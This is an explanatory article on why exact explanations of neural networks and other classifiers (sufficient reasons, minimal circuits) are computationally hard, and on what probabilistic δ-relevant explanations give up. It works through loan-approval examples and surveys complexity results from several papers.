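# Relaxed explanations of neural networks and other classifiers: what is given up to make them computable

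## What an exact explanation guarantees, and why it is hard to compute

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email. Some classifiers are small enough to read. A decision tree, for example, is a chart of yes/no questions, and anyone can follow the path from the first question to the answer. A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units, often millions of them, and a person who inspects the weights between the units learns very little. Two research communities try to explain the outputs of such models after training. Researchers in explainable AI mostly want to know which features of the input account for a prediction, while those in interpretability look for the parts inside the network that produce it.

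An exact explanation can be either the smallest set of input features that fixes the prediction whatever values the other features take, or the smallest part of the network that reproduces the output by itself. Nobody knows a fast general method for finding either, and there is strong theoretical evidence that none exists. Researchers therefore compute weaker explanations, such as feature sets that work with high probability, averages in place of decisions, gradient estimates in place of interventions, and circuits scored on a sample of inputs. Each keeps some properties of the exact explanation and loses others, and a user who doesn't know which were lost can easily read too much into the result.

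### Features and components

The definitions for input features follow *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020), which treats a classifier as a function from yes/no features to a yes/no answer. When the values of some features of an input are fixed and the rest are left free, a completion is any full input that agrees with the original on the fixed features. With $n$ features and $k$ of them fixed, there are $2^{n-k}$ completions. A set of features is a sufficient reason if fixing them gives the same prediction on every completion. Some papers call this an "abductive explanation".

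Suppose a bank's classifier receives four facts about an applicant: whether she owns a home, has a steady job, has little debt, and has a phone contract. It approves anyone who owns a home or has both a steady job and little debt. The phone contract makes no difference. One applicant answers yes to all four, and the classifier approves her. Home ownership alone is a sufficient reason for that approval, because the classifier approves all eight completions, meaning all the ways to fill in the other three facts. A steady job and little debt together are another sufficient reason. A steady job alone is not, because the classifier refuses applicants who have a steady job but are in debt and don't own a home.

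A component is any internal part of a network that a researcher can intervene on, such as a neuron, a connection between parts, or an attention head (a unit in language models that moves information between positions in a text). A circuit is a subset of components proposed as responsible for a behaviour. Its faithfulness is how closely it reproduces the full model's output when the activations of all other components are replaced with stand-in values.

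The bank's rule fits into a network with two hidden neurons. Neuron H outputs 1 for a homeowner and 0 otherwise. Neuron J adds the job and debt answers, subtracts 1, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise, so it outputs 1 only when both answers are yes. The output unit adds H and J and approves if the sum is at least 1. For the applicant with four yeses, the sum is 2. Setting J's activation to zero deletes it from the network and lowers the sum to 1, which still means approval. The circuit made of H and the output unit is therefore faithful to the decision on this applicant, though it recovers only half of the sum. It is not faithful in general, because the full network approves an applicant with no home, a steady job and little debt, while the circuit refuses the same applicant.

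Zero is only one possible replacement for a neuron's activation. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) repeat a common objection that zero is somewhat arbitrary and so can misrepresent what a neuron does in the context of the rest of the network. The alternatives are the neuron's average activation or its activation on another input. In activation patching, a researcher runs the network on one input, replaces one component's activation with its value from another input, and measures the change in the output. For the applicant without a home, J is 1 and the sum is 1. Replacing J with its value from an applicant who has no job, which is 0, turns the approval into a refusal. For the applicant with four yeses, the same patch lowers the sum from 2 to 1 and the approval stands. Patching H alone does not overturn it either,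 but patching both neurons does.

### Senses of "smallest"

An explanation is minimum-size if no valid explanation has fewer elements. It is subset-minimal if no proper subset of it is valid. For the applicant with four yeses, home ownership is a minimum-size sufficient reason. "Steady job, little debt" is subset-minimal, because neither fact suffices without the other, but it is not minimum-size. Local minimality is easier to test and requires only that removing any single element makes the explanation invalid. Removing several at once may still leave a valid explanation.

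How much weaker local minimality is than subset-minimality depends on the validity test. A test is monotone if adding elements to an explanation that passes never makes it fail. Sufficiency of input features is monotone because fixing another feature only removes completions, and those that remain already had the right prediction. Under a monotone test, locally minimal and subset-minimal explanations are the same. If a valid set $S$ has a valid proper subset $T$, removing any one element of $S$ that is not in $T$ leaves a set that still contains $T$ and therefore passes, so $S$ is not locally minimal. A simple procedure therefore finds a subset-minimal sufficient reason in $n$ checks. It starts with all $n$ features, considers each in turn, and permanently drops it if the remaining features are still sufficient.

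For circuits, the procedure can fail badly. Suppose three neurons contribute +2, +1 and −1 to a network's score on some input, for a full score of 2, and a circuit is valid if its score is within 0.5 of that. The first neuron alone passes. Adding the second gives 3, which fails, and adding the third brings the score back to 2, so the test is not monotone. The set of all three neurons is locally minimal, since removing any one of them gives 0, 1 or 3. A search that deletes one neuron at a time therefore deletes nothing and returns a circuit three times as large as necessary.

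### What an explanation can guarantee

Minimality is one of four separate guarantees that an explanation can carry:

1. It holds on every input in a stated domain. For a sufficient reason the domain is the set of all completions. For a circuit it may be a single input, a finite list, or every possible input.
2. It contains nothing superfluous, in one of the senses above.
3. Its scores have a bounded error. This applies to methods that attach a number to each feature or component.
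4. It comes out the same when someone recomputes it with another random seed, another sample of data or another order of search.

An exact explanation need not have all four properties. A minimum-size sufficient reason fully has the first two, but an input can have several such reasons, so two correct programs may return different ones. The set of all features is always a sufficient reason and never varies, but it is useless as an explanation. Exact activation patching has no error for the pair of inputs it is run on, but it implies nothing about any other pair.

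### The complexity classes

Complexity theorists sort problems by how the time to solve them grows with the size of the instance. The class P holds the yes/no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the instance's size. NP holds those whose yes answers have a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Such a group, called a clique, is easy to check, but nobody knows a way to find one that is significantly faster than trying all groups of 300. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. The class coNP holds the problems whose no answers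 have such certificates. Whether P equals NP is still open, though nearly everyone in the field believes that it does not.

The second level of the polynomial hierarchy, written $\Sigma_2^p$, contains the problems that would be in NP if an algorithm could solve any NP problem in a single step. A typical problem in this class is to decide whether there is a choice such that some condition holds for every response. Deciding whether there is a set of at most $k$ features such that every completion gets the same prediction is a problem of this form.

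PP is the class of problems that involve deciding whether more than half of an enormous number of possibilities pass a test that is quick to run on any one of them. It is the yes/no counterpart of #P, the class of counting problems. In NP^PP, one guesses a candidate and then checks it using a solver that answers any PP problem in a single step. Finding a small feature set that preserves the prediction on, say, 95% of completions has this form, which suggests that letting the prediction change with small probability need not make exact computation any easier. Barceló and colleagues adopt the standard belief that NP is harder than P, $\Sigma_2^p$ harder than NP, and counting harder still.

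### Sufficient reasons

Barceló and colleagues used these classes to compare kinds of model, counting a model as more interpretable if questions about its predictions are easier to answer. They studied decision trees (and a slightly more general kind of diagram), perceptrons (which compare a weighted sum of the features with a threshold), and multilayer perceptrons (the simplest kind of neural network, in which each layer of neurons feeds the next).

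| Question | Decision trees | Perceptrons | Multilayer perceptrons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set a sufficient reason? | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most $k$ features? | NP-complete | polynomial time | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| How many completions get a positive prediction? | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The middle row's entry for decision trees is surprising, because trees are the usual example of a model that people can understand. Finding a sufficient reason with the fewest features overall is hard even for a tree. But checking whether a set of features is sufficient is easy for a tree, as the row above shows, so dropping features one at a time finds a subset-minimal sufficient reason in polynomial time. A user who accepts that reason gives up only the guarantee that no other sufficient reason has fewer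 features.

For a perceptron, even that demand is easy to meet, because each feature raises or lowers the sum independently of the others. An algorithm can rank the features by how far flipping each one would move the sum towards the opposite prediction, and fix the top $k$. If those features are not sufficient, no other set of $k$ features is.

For neural networks, even checking whether a given set of features is a sufficient reason is hard. A neuron of the usual kind can act as an AND gate or a NOT gate, so a network can encode any logical formula. If such a network outputs 0 on some input, the empty set is a sufficient reason for that output exactly when no input makes the formula true, and deciding this is a standard coNP-complete problem. Finding a small sufficient reason also requires choosing among feature sets, which raises the problem to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.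 Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding small sufficient reasons remains NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer.

The bottom row matters to anyone hoping that a probabilistic guarantee will be easier to compute. If the free features take their values uniformly and independently, the probability that the prediction stays the same is the number of completions that preserve it divided by the total number of completions. For perceptrons, checking that every completion preserves the prediction is easy, but computing this probability exactly is #P-complete. The count can be approximated efficiently to within any chosen percentage for perceptrons but, under standard assumptions, not for multilayer perceptrons. For multilayer perceptrons, such an approximation would have to distinguish a count of zero from a count of one, and so would decide whether a formula has a solution.

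### Circuits

The corresponding question about components is whether, given a multilayer perceptron, an input and a number $u$, some circuit of at most $u$ neurons still gives the network's output on that input when everything else is deleted. Adolfi and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-complete. If the circuit has to agree with the network on every possible input, the problem is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete. Programmers can efficiently translate the one-input problem into a logical satisfiability problem and use the mature solvers for such problems, but no such efficient translation is available for the version that covers all inputs unless NP and $\Sigma_2^p$ are equal.

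A proof of the one-input result uses cliques, which are sets of vertices in a graph where every two share an edge. Given a graph and a number $k$, we can build a network with one input neuron, a neuron for each vertex, a neuron for each edge, and one output neuron. An edge neuron fires only if the neurons for both of its endpoints are in the circuit and active. The output neuron gives 1 only if at least $k(k-1)/2$ edge neurons fire. The task is to find a circuit of at most $k(k-1)/2 + k + 2$ neurons that still outputs 1. This limit leaves room for the input, the output, $k$ vertices and $k(k-1)/2$ edges, and $k$ vertices have that many edges between them only if they form a clique. For $k = 3$ the limit is eight neurons and the circuit corresponds to a triangle in the graph. A fast method for finding small circuits would therefore also find cliques quickly.

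All of this network's non-zero weights equal 1, and it has four layers however large the graph is, so the hardness does not come from depth. Adolfi and colleagues make the point more generally with parameterized complexity. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) if some algorithm solves it in time that may grow arbitrarily fast in certain chosen quantities but stays polynomial in the size of the instance. Finding small sufficient circuits is W[1]-hard, which presumably rules out such an algorithm, even when the chosen quantities include all of the network's depth, its numbers of inputs and outputs, its largest weight and bias, and the size of the circuit. Adding the total number of neurons makes the problem tractable, but only because the running time may then grow fast enough to try every subset of them.

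The minimum-size sufficient circuit is also hard to approximate. No polynomial-time algorithm always comes within a fixed number of neurons of the optimum, and none can get as close to it as we like in percentage terms. The second result still allows for an algorithm that is always within, say, a factor of ten. Adolfi and colleagues also rule out algorithms that are right on all but a small number of instances, right with high probability, or always right and usually fast.

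Activation patching can be formalised as the problem of finding a small set of neurons such that, with their activations taken from an input $y$ and all other activations from an input $x$, the network gives its output for $y$, and this holds for every $x$ on a given list. This problem is also NP-complete, as is finding a small set of neurons whose deletion changes the output. Counting the sufficient circuits for an input is #P-complete. The easy problems don't require a search over combinations. For example, a program can find neurons that respond strongly to one group of inputs and weakly to another by inspecting each neuron separately. Their analysis leaves open the complexity of finding a subset-minimal circuit with no limit on its size, a problem that matters a good deal in practice.

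Adolfi and colleagues instead propose the quasi-minimal circuit, a circuit that gives the right output on the input in question, together with one neuron in it, the breaking point, whose removal makes the output wrong. Deleting neurons from the full network one at a time, in any order, finds such a circuit in polynomial time. The output is right at the start and missing at the end, so some deletion must turn a right output into a wrong one. The circuit just before that deletion is quasi-minimal, and the deleted neuron is its breaking point. The same idea works for patching. The circuit keeps the guarantee on its stated input but loses most of the guarantee against superfluous parts, since only one of its neurons is certain to matter. Greedy circuit pruning, the common method of removing components whose loss has little effect, also runs in polynomial time, and Adolfi and colleagues think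 it finds circuits of roughly this kind.

### Assumptions and worst cases

All these hardness results depend on conjectures, and in October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published algorithms that refute a well-known conjecture of this type, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It held that 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem about logical formulas, takes time $2^{cn}$ on $n$ variables for some constant $c > 0$. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) goes through the consequences. Lower bounds that assumed the hypothesis to name a specific running time lose that support, while results that assume only that P differs from NP stand. The fixed-parameter results for circuits assume that FPT differs from W[1]. The Exponential Time Hypothesis implied this, but refuting the hypothesis does not refute it, and Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT $\neq$ W[1]*,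 uses this assumption to recover many of the lost bounds.

For practice, it matters more that the results describe worst cases. They rule out a fast algorithm that succeeds on every network, and the proofs use artificial networks built from graphs and formulas. Individual instances of a hard problem can still be solvable, though sometimes only with a great deal of computation. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes the search for the shortest round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden, an instance of the NP-hard travelling salesman problem. Keld Helsgaun found a route in March 2003. Proving that no shorter one existed took until May 2004 and the equivalent of about 85 years on a single processor.

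Trained networks might likewise have some structure that makes their circuits easy to find. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence is against it, because existing search methods often disagree with one another and return unfaithful circuits. That evidence is indirect, since a poor method can also fail on an easy problem. Redundancy could plausibly make some instances easy, because a search is more likely to find a circuit that suffices for a behaviour if the network contains many of them. But that circuit would be only one of many competing explanations, and a second search may well return another.

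## Letting the prediction change with small probability

A sufficient reason has to preserve the prediction on every completion, so one odd completion among millions can force another feature into it. An obvious way to get smaller explanations is to tolerate a few exceptions. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2021), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions*, made this idea precise. Take a classifier $f$ with $n$ yes/no features, an input $x$ and a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1. A set $S$ of features is a δ-relevant set for $x$ if

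$$\Pr_z\left[f(z)=f(x)\mid z_S=x_S\right]\ \ge\ \delta.$$

Here $z$ is a random input, and the condition $z_S=x_S$ means that $z$ agrees with $x$ on the features in $S$. Such a $z$ is a random completion of $S$. The probability on the left is the precision of $S$. Wäldchen and colleagues draw the features outside $S$ uniformly and independently, so the precision is the share of completions that get the same prediction as $x$.

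At $\delta=1$, every completion must get the same prediction as the original input, so the $\delta$-relevant sets are exactly the sufficient reasons. At $\delta=0.95$, up to 5% of the completions may get a different prediction.

These sets have several names. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) calls them δ-sufficient reasons. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (Izza, Huang and colleagues, 2022) calls them weak probabilistic abductive explanations, and drops the "weak" when a set is subset-minimal. An older term is "probabilistic prime implicant", which the survey *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) traces to early work on the complexity of these sets. *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck, 2021) calls the precision the "same-decision probability".

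### A worked example

Suppose a second bank approves every small loan, but approves a large loan only if the applicant has a steady job and owns a home. Let $z_1$ be 1 for a large loan, $z_2$ for a steady job and $z_3$ for a home. The classifier outputs 1, meaning approval, when $z_1 = 0$ or when $z_2$ and $z_3$ are both 1. Wäldchen and colleagues use the same rule, with the features in a different order, as their example of a logical formula written as a neural network.

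An applicant with a steady job and a home asks for a large loan, which makes her input (1,1,1), and the bank approves it. These are the precisions of all eight feature sets:

| Fixed features | Completions | Approved | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 8 | 5 | 0.625 |
| {1} large loan | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| {2} steady job | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| {3} home | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| {1,2} | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| {1,3} | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
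| {2,3} | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| {1,2,3} | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The job and the home together are the only subset-minimal sufficient reason. At $\delta=0.75$, either one alone is enough. At $\delta=0.6$, even the empty set counts as an explanation, because the bank approves five of the eight possible applications.

The precision of the empty set is the base rate of the prediction, so the empty set is a valid explanation whenever δ is at or below that rate. This matters when a classifier makes the same prediction for most inputs. If a bank approves 96% of all possible applications, then at $\delta=0.95$ every successful applicant can get an empty explanation. To interpret δ, a user therefore has to compare it with the base rate.

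### Adding a feature can lower the precision

In the table, fixing the loan size lowers the precision from 0.625 to 0.25, and adding it to an explanation that already fixes the steady job lowers the precision from 0.75 to 0.5. A large loan counts against approval, so an explanation that includes it describes applicants whom the bank refuses more often. With uniform features, the precision after freeing a feature is the average of the precision with that feature at its actual value and the precision with it at the opposite value. For loan size these are 0.25 and 1, and their average is 0.625. Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2021) point out in *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* that removing a feature can change both the number of completions and the number that keep the prediction, so the ratio between them can rise or fall.

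The validity test is therefore not monotone when $\delta$ is below 1, and a locally minimal set may not be subset-minimal. Arenas and colleagues give a worst case, a decision tree with three features. Their numbers fit a rule that answers yes unless exactly two of the features are 1. For the input (1,1,1), the full set has precision 1, every pair and every single feature has 0.5, and the empty set has 0.625. At $\delta=0.6$, a program that deletes one feature at a time cannot delete any, so it returns all three features even though the empty set is valid. Such cases seem to be uncommon. In the experiments of their 2022 paper, Izza and colleagues found that locally minimal sets were usually subset-minimal too.

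Changing the definition can restore monotonicity. In the 2021 paper, Izza and colleagues propose bounding the joint probability that a random input agrees with $x$ on $S$ and gets a different prediction. Adding a feature to $S$ can never increase this probability. But it is also small whenever few inputs agree with $x$ on $S$. Fewer than one random input in a thousand agrees with $x$ on any given ten yes/no features, so any ten such features pass a tolerance of 0.001, however low their precision.

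Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, instead average the precision over all inputs, with each input fixing the chosen features at its own values. They prove that this average never falls when the set of chosen features grows, whatever the distribution. For the bank's rule, the average precision is about 0.53 for the empty set and about 0.81 for loan size alone. Loan size determines the decision for everyone who wants a small loan and makes refusal likely for everyone else. This is useful information about the classifier as a whole but a poor explanation for the applicant above, who got her loan despite its size.

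### How much smaller the explanations get

The gain can be very large. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) describes a model with 1,000 features, each either 0 or 1. The first feature has weight 1,000 and the other 999 have weight 1 each. The model adds up the weights of the features that are 1 and answers yes if the total is at least 1,250. When every feature is 1, the total is 1,999, so the answer is yes.

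Every subset-minimal sufficient reason for this answer has 251 features, the first one and any 250 of the others. The first is required because the others can reach only 999 without it. With it, the worst completion sets every free feature to 0, so the reason must include 250 others to reach the threshold. Yet the first feature alone has a precision of at least 0.999999. The prediction changes only if fewer than 250 of 999 fair coin flips come up heads, and the expected number is about 500, with a standard deviation of about 16. The exact explanation is long and also arbitrary, since the small features are interchangeable and a reader learns nothing from which 250 a program picked.

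The gain is smaller on real data. Wang and colleagues trained an ensemble of decision trees on the Adult dataset of census records, keeping 11 features so that they could find minimum-size sufficient reasons by brute force. These reasons contained 4.3 features on average, or 39% of the total. Sets of two features, or 18%, reached an average precision of 0.95 under a distribution learned from the data, and single features reached 0.88. The precision of the two-feature sets varied across test inputs, with a standard deviation of 0.08, so some fell below 0.95. Wang and colleagues expect the difference in size to grow with more features or more complex models.

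The main argument for the relaxation is that exact explanations can be too large. Subercaseaux and colleagues cite the psychologist George Miller's 1956 paper on human information processing for the view that explanations with more than nine features are probably too large for people to use. Wäldchen and colleagues argue that exact explanations have a more basic problem with images, because an attacker can often change a classifier's prediction by altering a small region, known as an adversarial patch. A sufficient reason has to rule out every such patch, so it must cover much of the image, however small the object that led to the prediction. They add that many practical methods already rely on the relaxed notion without defining it, because they estimate how a prediction changes when unimportant features vary at random.

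The length of an explanation depends heavily on the chosen δ. Subercaseaux and colleagues prove that for any δ below 1 and any increase in δ, however small, the smallest valid set for some linear models grows by a factor almost as large as the square root of the number of features. A user who asks for slightly more certainty may therefore get a much longer explanation, and there is rarely a principled reason to prefer one threshold to the other.

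### The precision depends on the distribution

The figure of 0.999999 depends on the coin flips as well as the model. Suppose that each of the 999 small features is 1 with probability 0.2 instead of 0.5. They then contribute about 200 on average, less than the 250 required for the prediction, and the precision of the first feature alone falls below 0.001. The 251-feature sufficient reasons remain valid, because they hold whatever values the other features take.

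Correlations between features have a similar effect, even if the frequency of each feature stays the same. The second bank refuses an applicant with a steady job only if the applicant wants a large loan and has no home. Assume that half of all applicants want a large loan and half own a home, whatever their job. If the two features are independent, the bank refuses a quarter of applicants with steady jobs, and the precision of {steady job} is 0.75. If homeowners tend to borrow more, so that 90% of applicants have both features or neither, the bank refuses only 5% of applicants with steady jobs, and the precision is 0.95. If 90% of applicants have exactly one of the two features, the precision is 0.55.

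If the distribution gives probability zero to tenants who request large loans, a steady job can have precision 1 without being a sufficient reason, because the bank would still refuse a large loan to a tenant with a steady job. Precision 1 amounts to sufficiency only if every completion has nonzero probability.

Wang and colleagues argue for using the distribution of the data, since independent draws produce improbable or impossible inputs whose classification may not matter much. The choice made a large difference when they tested Anchors, a popular method that searches for high-precision sets by perturbing the input. They set its target precision to 0.95 on images of handwritten 3s and 5s, but its explanations averaged 0.66 under a distribution learned from the images. Anchors estimates precision from samples, which adds some error, but Wang and colleagues see the mismatch between perturbed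 and real inputs as a main weakness of such methods.

Learning the distribution of realistic images is difficult, however. Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, note that a group of pixels large enough to identify an object will almost never occur twice in the same dataset, so nobody can read the conditional probabilities off the data. Researchers have to fill in the free pixels with some model, and errors in either direction mislead:

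- Independent noise can create features that the image never had. If a program selects a cat-shaped region of an all-black picture and fills the rest with noise, a black cat appears, and a classifier may detect it.
- A generative model trained on the data can hide a faulty classifier. Given only the pixels of a ship, it paints water around the ship, because ships in the dataset are always on water. A classifier that looks only at the water then gives the right answer, and the ship's pixels get a high precision although the classifier ignores them.

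The ship example can be reduced to two yes/no features, ship and water, with a classifier that reads only water. If water is present half the time, whether or not there is a ship, {ship} has precision 0.5. This correctly suggests that the ship does not determine the prediction. If 98% of ships are on water, {ship} has precision 0.98. Both numbers are correct. The first measures how the classifier responds when the features vary separately, and the second measures how well the ship predicts its output on typical data. A user who sees only the second could miss that the classifier may fail on a ship in dry dock.

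Unrealistic completions also make deliberate deception possible. A developer can build a classifier that behaves one way on realistic inputs and another way on everything else. If an explanation method mostly draws unrealistic completions, its results mostly reflect behaviour that never occurs in real use. Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues cite several demonstrations in which researchers manipulated popular explanation methods this way, in some cases to conceal a model's discrimination.

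### Where the exceptions lie

Even under the right distribution, the precision gives only the share of exceptions, not which completions they are. One of the decision trees of Izza, Huang and colleagues has a single-feature explanation with a precision of 15/16, and a reader could find the exception by checking all 16 completions. With 40 free yes/no features, a precision of 0.95 leaves about 55 billion exceptions, and how harmful they are depends on what they have in common.

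The inputs whose prediction changes may all fall in one subgroup. For example, a bank might approve everyone with a steady job except the residents of one of 32 districts, with five yes/no features encoding the address. For an approved applicant who lives elsewhere, {steady job} has a precision of 31/32, or about 0.97, which meets the threshold $\delta=0.95$. This explanation contains no address feature, although the bank refuses every resident of that district. An exact sufficient reason would add just one address feature whose value differs between the applicant and that district, which would show that the bank's decisions depend on where people live.

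Exceptions may also be easy to produce deliberately, and the precision does not show whether they are. Suppose a classifier reverses its answer whenever 20 particular features show one particular pattern. About one random draw in a million has this pattern, so a set that leaves those features free can still have a precision above 0.999999. An attacker who controls the 20 features gets the reversed answer every time. In the linear model of Subercaseaux and colleagues, a set with similar precision gives much better protection, because an attacker who leaves the first feature alone has to set at least 750 others to 0.

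Izza, Huang and colleagues make the more general objection that if the same explanation fits both an approved and a declined loan application, it does not help explain why the bank declined one of them. They direct this at heuristic methods without guarantees, and recommend δ-relevant sets for shortening exact explanations. But the objection applies to those sets too. Whenever the precision is below 1, at least one completion has all the listed features and gets a different prediction. The threshold δ limits how common such completions are. That limit is useful to someone who wants to know what usually drives a decision, but much less useful to an applicant who is one of the exceptions.

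Adversarial patches give a reason both for and against the relaxation. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues cite them to explain why exact explanations of image classifiers grow too large to be useful. But those explanations are large because a patch almost anywhere in the picture can fool the classifier. A small set of pixels, which is easier to read, can have high precision because random completions almost never contain a working patch. Ignoring the rare completions that do is probably acceptable for an archive that sorts holiday photos. In a system that people have a motive to fool, however, those completions are the ones that matter, and a set of pixels can reach a high δ without ruling them out.

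## Finding a small δ-relevant set

A program that looks for a small δ-relevant set has to choose which features to fix and check that the precision of its choice is at least δ. Tolerating exceptions generally makes both tasks harder. The check has to count all the bad completions instead of searching for one. The test is also no longer monotone, so the program cannot safely decide on features one at a time. Existing methods differ mainly in which task they simplify and what they give up in return.

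### Circuits and neural networks

Wäldchen and colleagues proved that deciding whether an input has a δ-relevant set of at most $k$ features is NP^PP-complete for any fixed δ strictly between 0 and 1. Their classifiers are Boolean circuits, which combine yes/no values through AND, OR and NOT gates. The hardness extends to neural networks, because a network can simulate any such circuit. The exact problem, with δ = 1, is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete. NP^PP contains that class and the rest of the polynomial hierarchy, so in theory the relaxed problem is at least as hard as the exact one.

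The proof starts from a standard NP^PP-complete problem, which is to decide whether the first $k$ variables of a logical formula can be set so that more than half of the settings of the other variables make it true. A program searching for an explanation can choose which features to fix, but their values come from the input. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore give each of the $k$ variables two copies, and use an input in which the first copy is 0 and the second is 1. Fixing the first copy then amounts to setting the variable to 0, and fixing the second amounts to setting it to 1. If the two copies of any variable disagree, an extra random feature decides whether the classifier returns the formula's value or its opposite, so these cases split evenly between yes and no and cannot affect which answer has the majority. Further steps ensure that fixing other features gives no advantage, and move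 the threshold from one half to δ.

The counting is hard only because the precision may be very close to δ. Few users care whether it is 0.9501 or 0.9499, so Wäldchen and colleagues also study a version with a gap γ. The answer must be yes if some set of at most $k$ features has precision δ or more, and no if every such set has precision below δ − γ. Otherwise, either answer is acceptable. A program can check a set by drawing $2\ln 3/\gamma^2$ random completions and accepting the set if the prediction stays the same in at least a fraction δ − γ/2 of them. It errs with probability at most one third, and drawing more samples can make this probability as small as the user likes. For γ = 0.05 the formula gives 879 completions, regardless of how many features the classifier has. The gap moves the problem from NP^PP to NP^BPP, where BPP is the class of problems that a randomised polynomial-time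 algorithm answers correctly at least two thirds of the time.

Choosing the features remains hard. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates the minimum size to within a factor of $d^{1-\alpha}$, where $d$ is the number of features and α is any constant between 0 and 1. This holds with or without the gap. Returning all $d$ features already achieves a factor of $d$ whenever the best set is not empty, so if P ≠ NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a much better factor.

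Kozachinskiy (2023) sketches the argument in *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees*. The argument replaces each variable of a formula with the AND of a large group of new features, all equal to 1 in the input. If an explanation fixes a whole group, the variable is 1. If it leaves the group free, a random completion almost always puts a 0 in the group, which makes the variable 0. Choosing features thus amounts to choosing values for the variables. If the formula has a solution, some choice makes it true on nearly every completion, and if it has none, no choice makes it true on any completion.

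The last step adds a much larger block of features and makes the classifier also output yes when all of them are 1. This guarantees a yes on the input being explained. When the formula has no solution, the classifier outputs yes only if every feature in the block is 1. If an explanation leaves $j$ of these features free, a random completion sets them all to 1 with probability $2^{-j}$, so even a precision of 0.25 requires fixing all but two of the block's features.

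For any ε > 0, no efficient algorithm can distinguish two kinds of input. The first kind has a set of at most $n^\varepsilon$ features with precision 1 − ε. For the second, every set with precision ε or more contains at least $n - n^\varepsilon$ of the $n$ features. The theorem concerns growth, not any particular size, but $n$ = 10,000 and ε = 0.25 illustrate the contrast. The first kind of input would have a set of at most ten features with precision 0.75, while the second would need at least 9,990 features for a precision of 0.25.

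### Decision trees

Counting is easy for a decision tree because a program can compute the probability that a random completion reaches each leaf, then add up the probabilities for the leaves that give the original prediction. Any remaining hardness in finding a small δ-relevant set must come from choosing the features.

Arenas and colleagues show that, for every fixed δ above 0, no polynomial-time algorithm finds a minimum-size δ-relevant set for a decision tree unless P = NP. The same is true of subset-minimal sets when δ is part of the input, although a simple procedure finds exact subset-minimal sufficient reasons quickly. They leave open whether subset-minimal sets are also hard to find when δ is fixed at a particular value, such as 0.95.

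The proof for subset-minimal sets considers whether a given set has a proper subset with precision at least as high. It encodes this as a question about formulas made of short clauses, in which some variables have set values and the others are random. The question is whether some of the set variables can be released without lowering the expected number of true clauses. Releasing one variable may lower that number even when releasing two together would not, so a program may have to consider combinations. A reduction from the clique problem shows that this is NP-hard even with two variables per clause. The proof then constructs a decision tree whose probability of answering yes equals the expected share of true clauses, which shows that the problem is also NP-hard for explanations.

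Kozachinskiy extends the strong inapproximability result to trees. The argument for circuits does not carry over directly, because a program can easily check whether a tree is satisfiable by looking for a leaf labelled yes. Kozachinskiy starts instead from a problem in which each clause lists $k$ variables, exactly one of which must be 1. For large enough $k$, it is NP-hard to tell instances where some assignment satisfies every clause from those where no assignment satisfies more than half. A first tree turns this into a small difference in precision, 7/8 against slightly less. Combining many independent copies of the tree and counting their yes outputs widens the difference, but the combined tree's depth then grows with $(\log m)^2$, where $m$ is the number of clauses. Its size is quasi-polynomial, meaning of the form $2^{(\log m)^c}$ for a constant $c$, so the result assumes that no algorithm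 solves SAT, the satisfiability problem for logical formulas, in quasi-polynomial time. This assumption is slightly stronger than P ≠ NP.

The 2025 journal version of the paper by Arenas and colleagues adds "sharp non-approximability results under a widely believed complexity hypothesis". The hypothesis is probably Kozachinskiy's, since ML Anthology's publication list *Arenas, Marcelo* includes Kozachinskiy as a coauthor of that version. The algorithms in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but they do not by themselves refute this one. A $2^{o(n)}$ algorithm for 3-SAT can still be far slower than quasi-polynomial, since a running time of $2^{\sqrt{n}}$, for example, eventually exceeds every quasi-polynomial bound. On that evidence Kozachinskiy's hypothesis still stands, and the hardness of exact minimisation does not depend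 on it.

### Deleting one feature at a time

Greedy deletion already fails on the three-feature classifier of Arenas and colleagues, where it keeps every feature although the empty set is valid. The failure gets worse with more features. Suppose a classifier takes ten features and outputs yes unless exactly one of them is 0, and the input is all ones. If $j$ features are free, exactly $j$ of the $2^j$ completions contain a single 0, so the precision is $1 - j/2^j$. That is 0.5 with one or two features free, 0.75 with four, and 0.99 with all ten. At δ = 0.95, greedy deletion stops at once and returns all ten features, when the correct answer is the empty set. Trying every pair also fails, because the search would have to delete eight features in one step to bring the precision back above 0.95.

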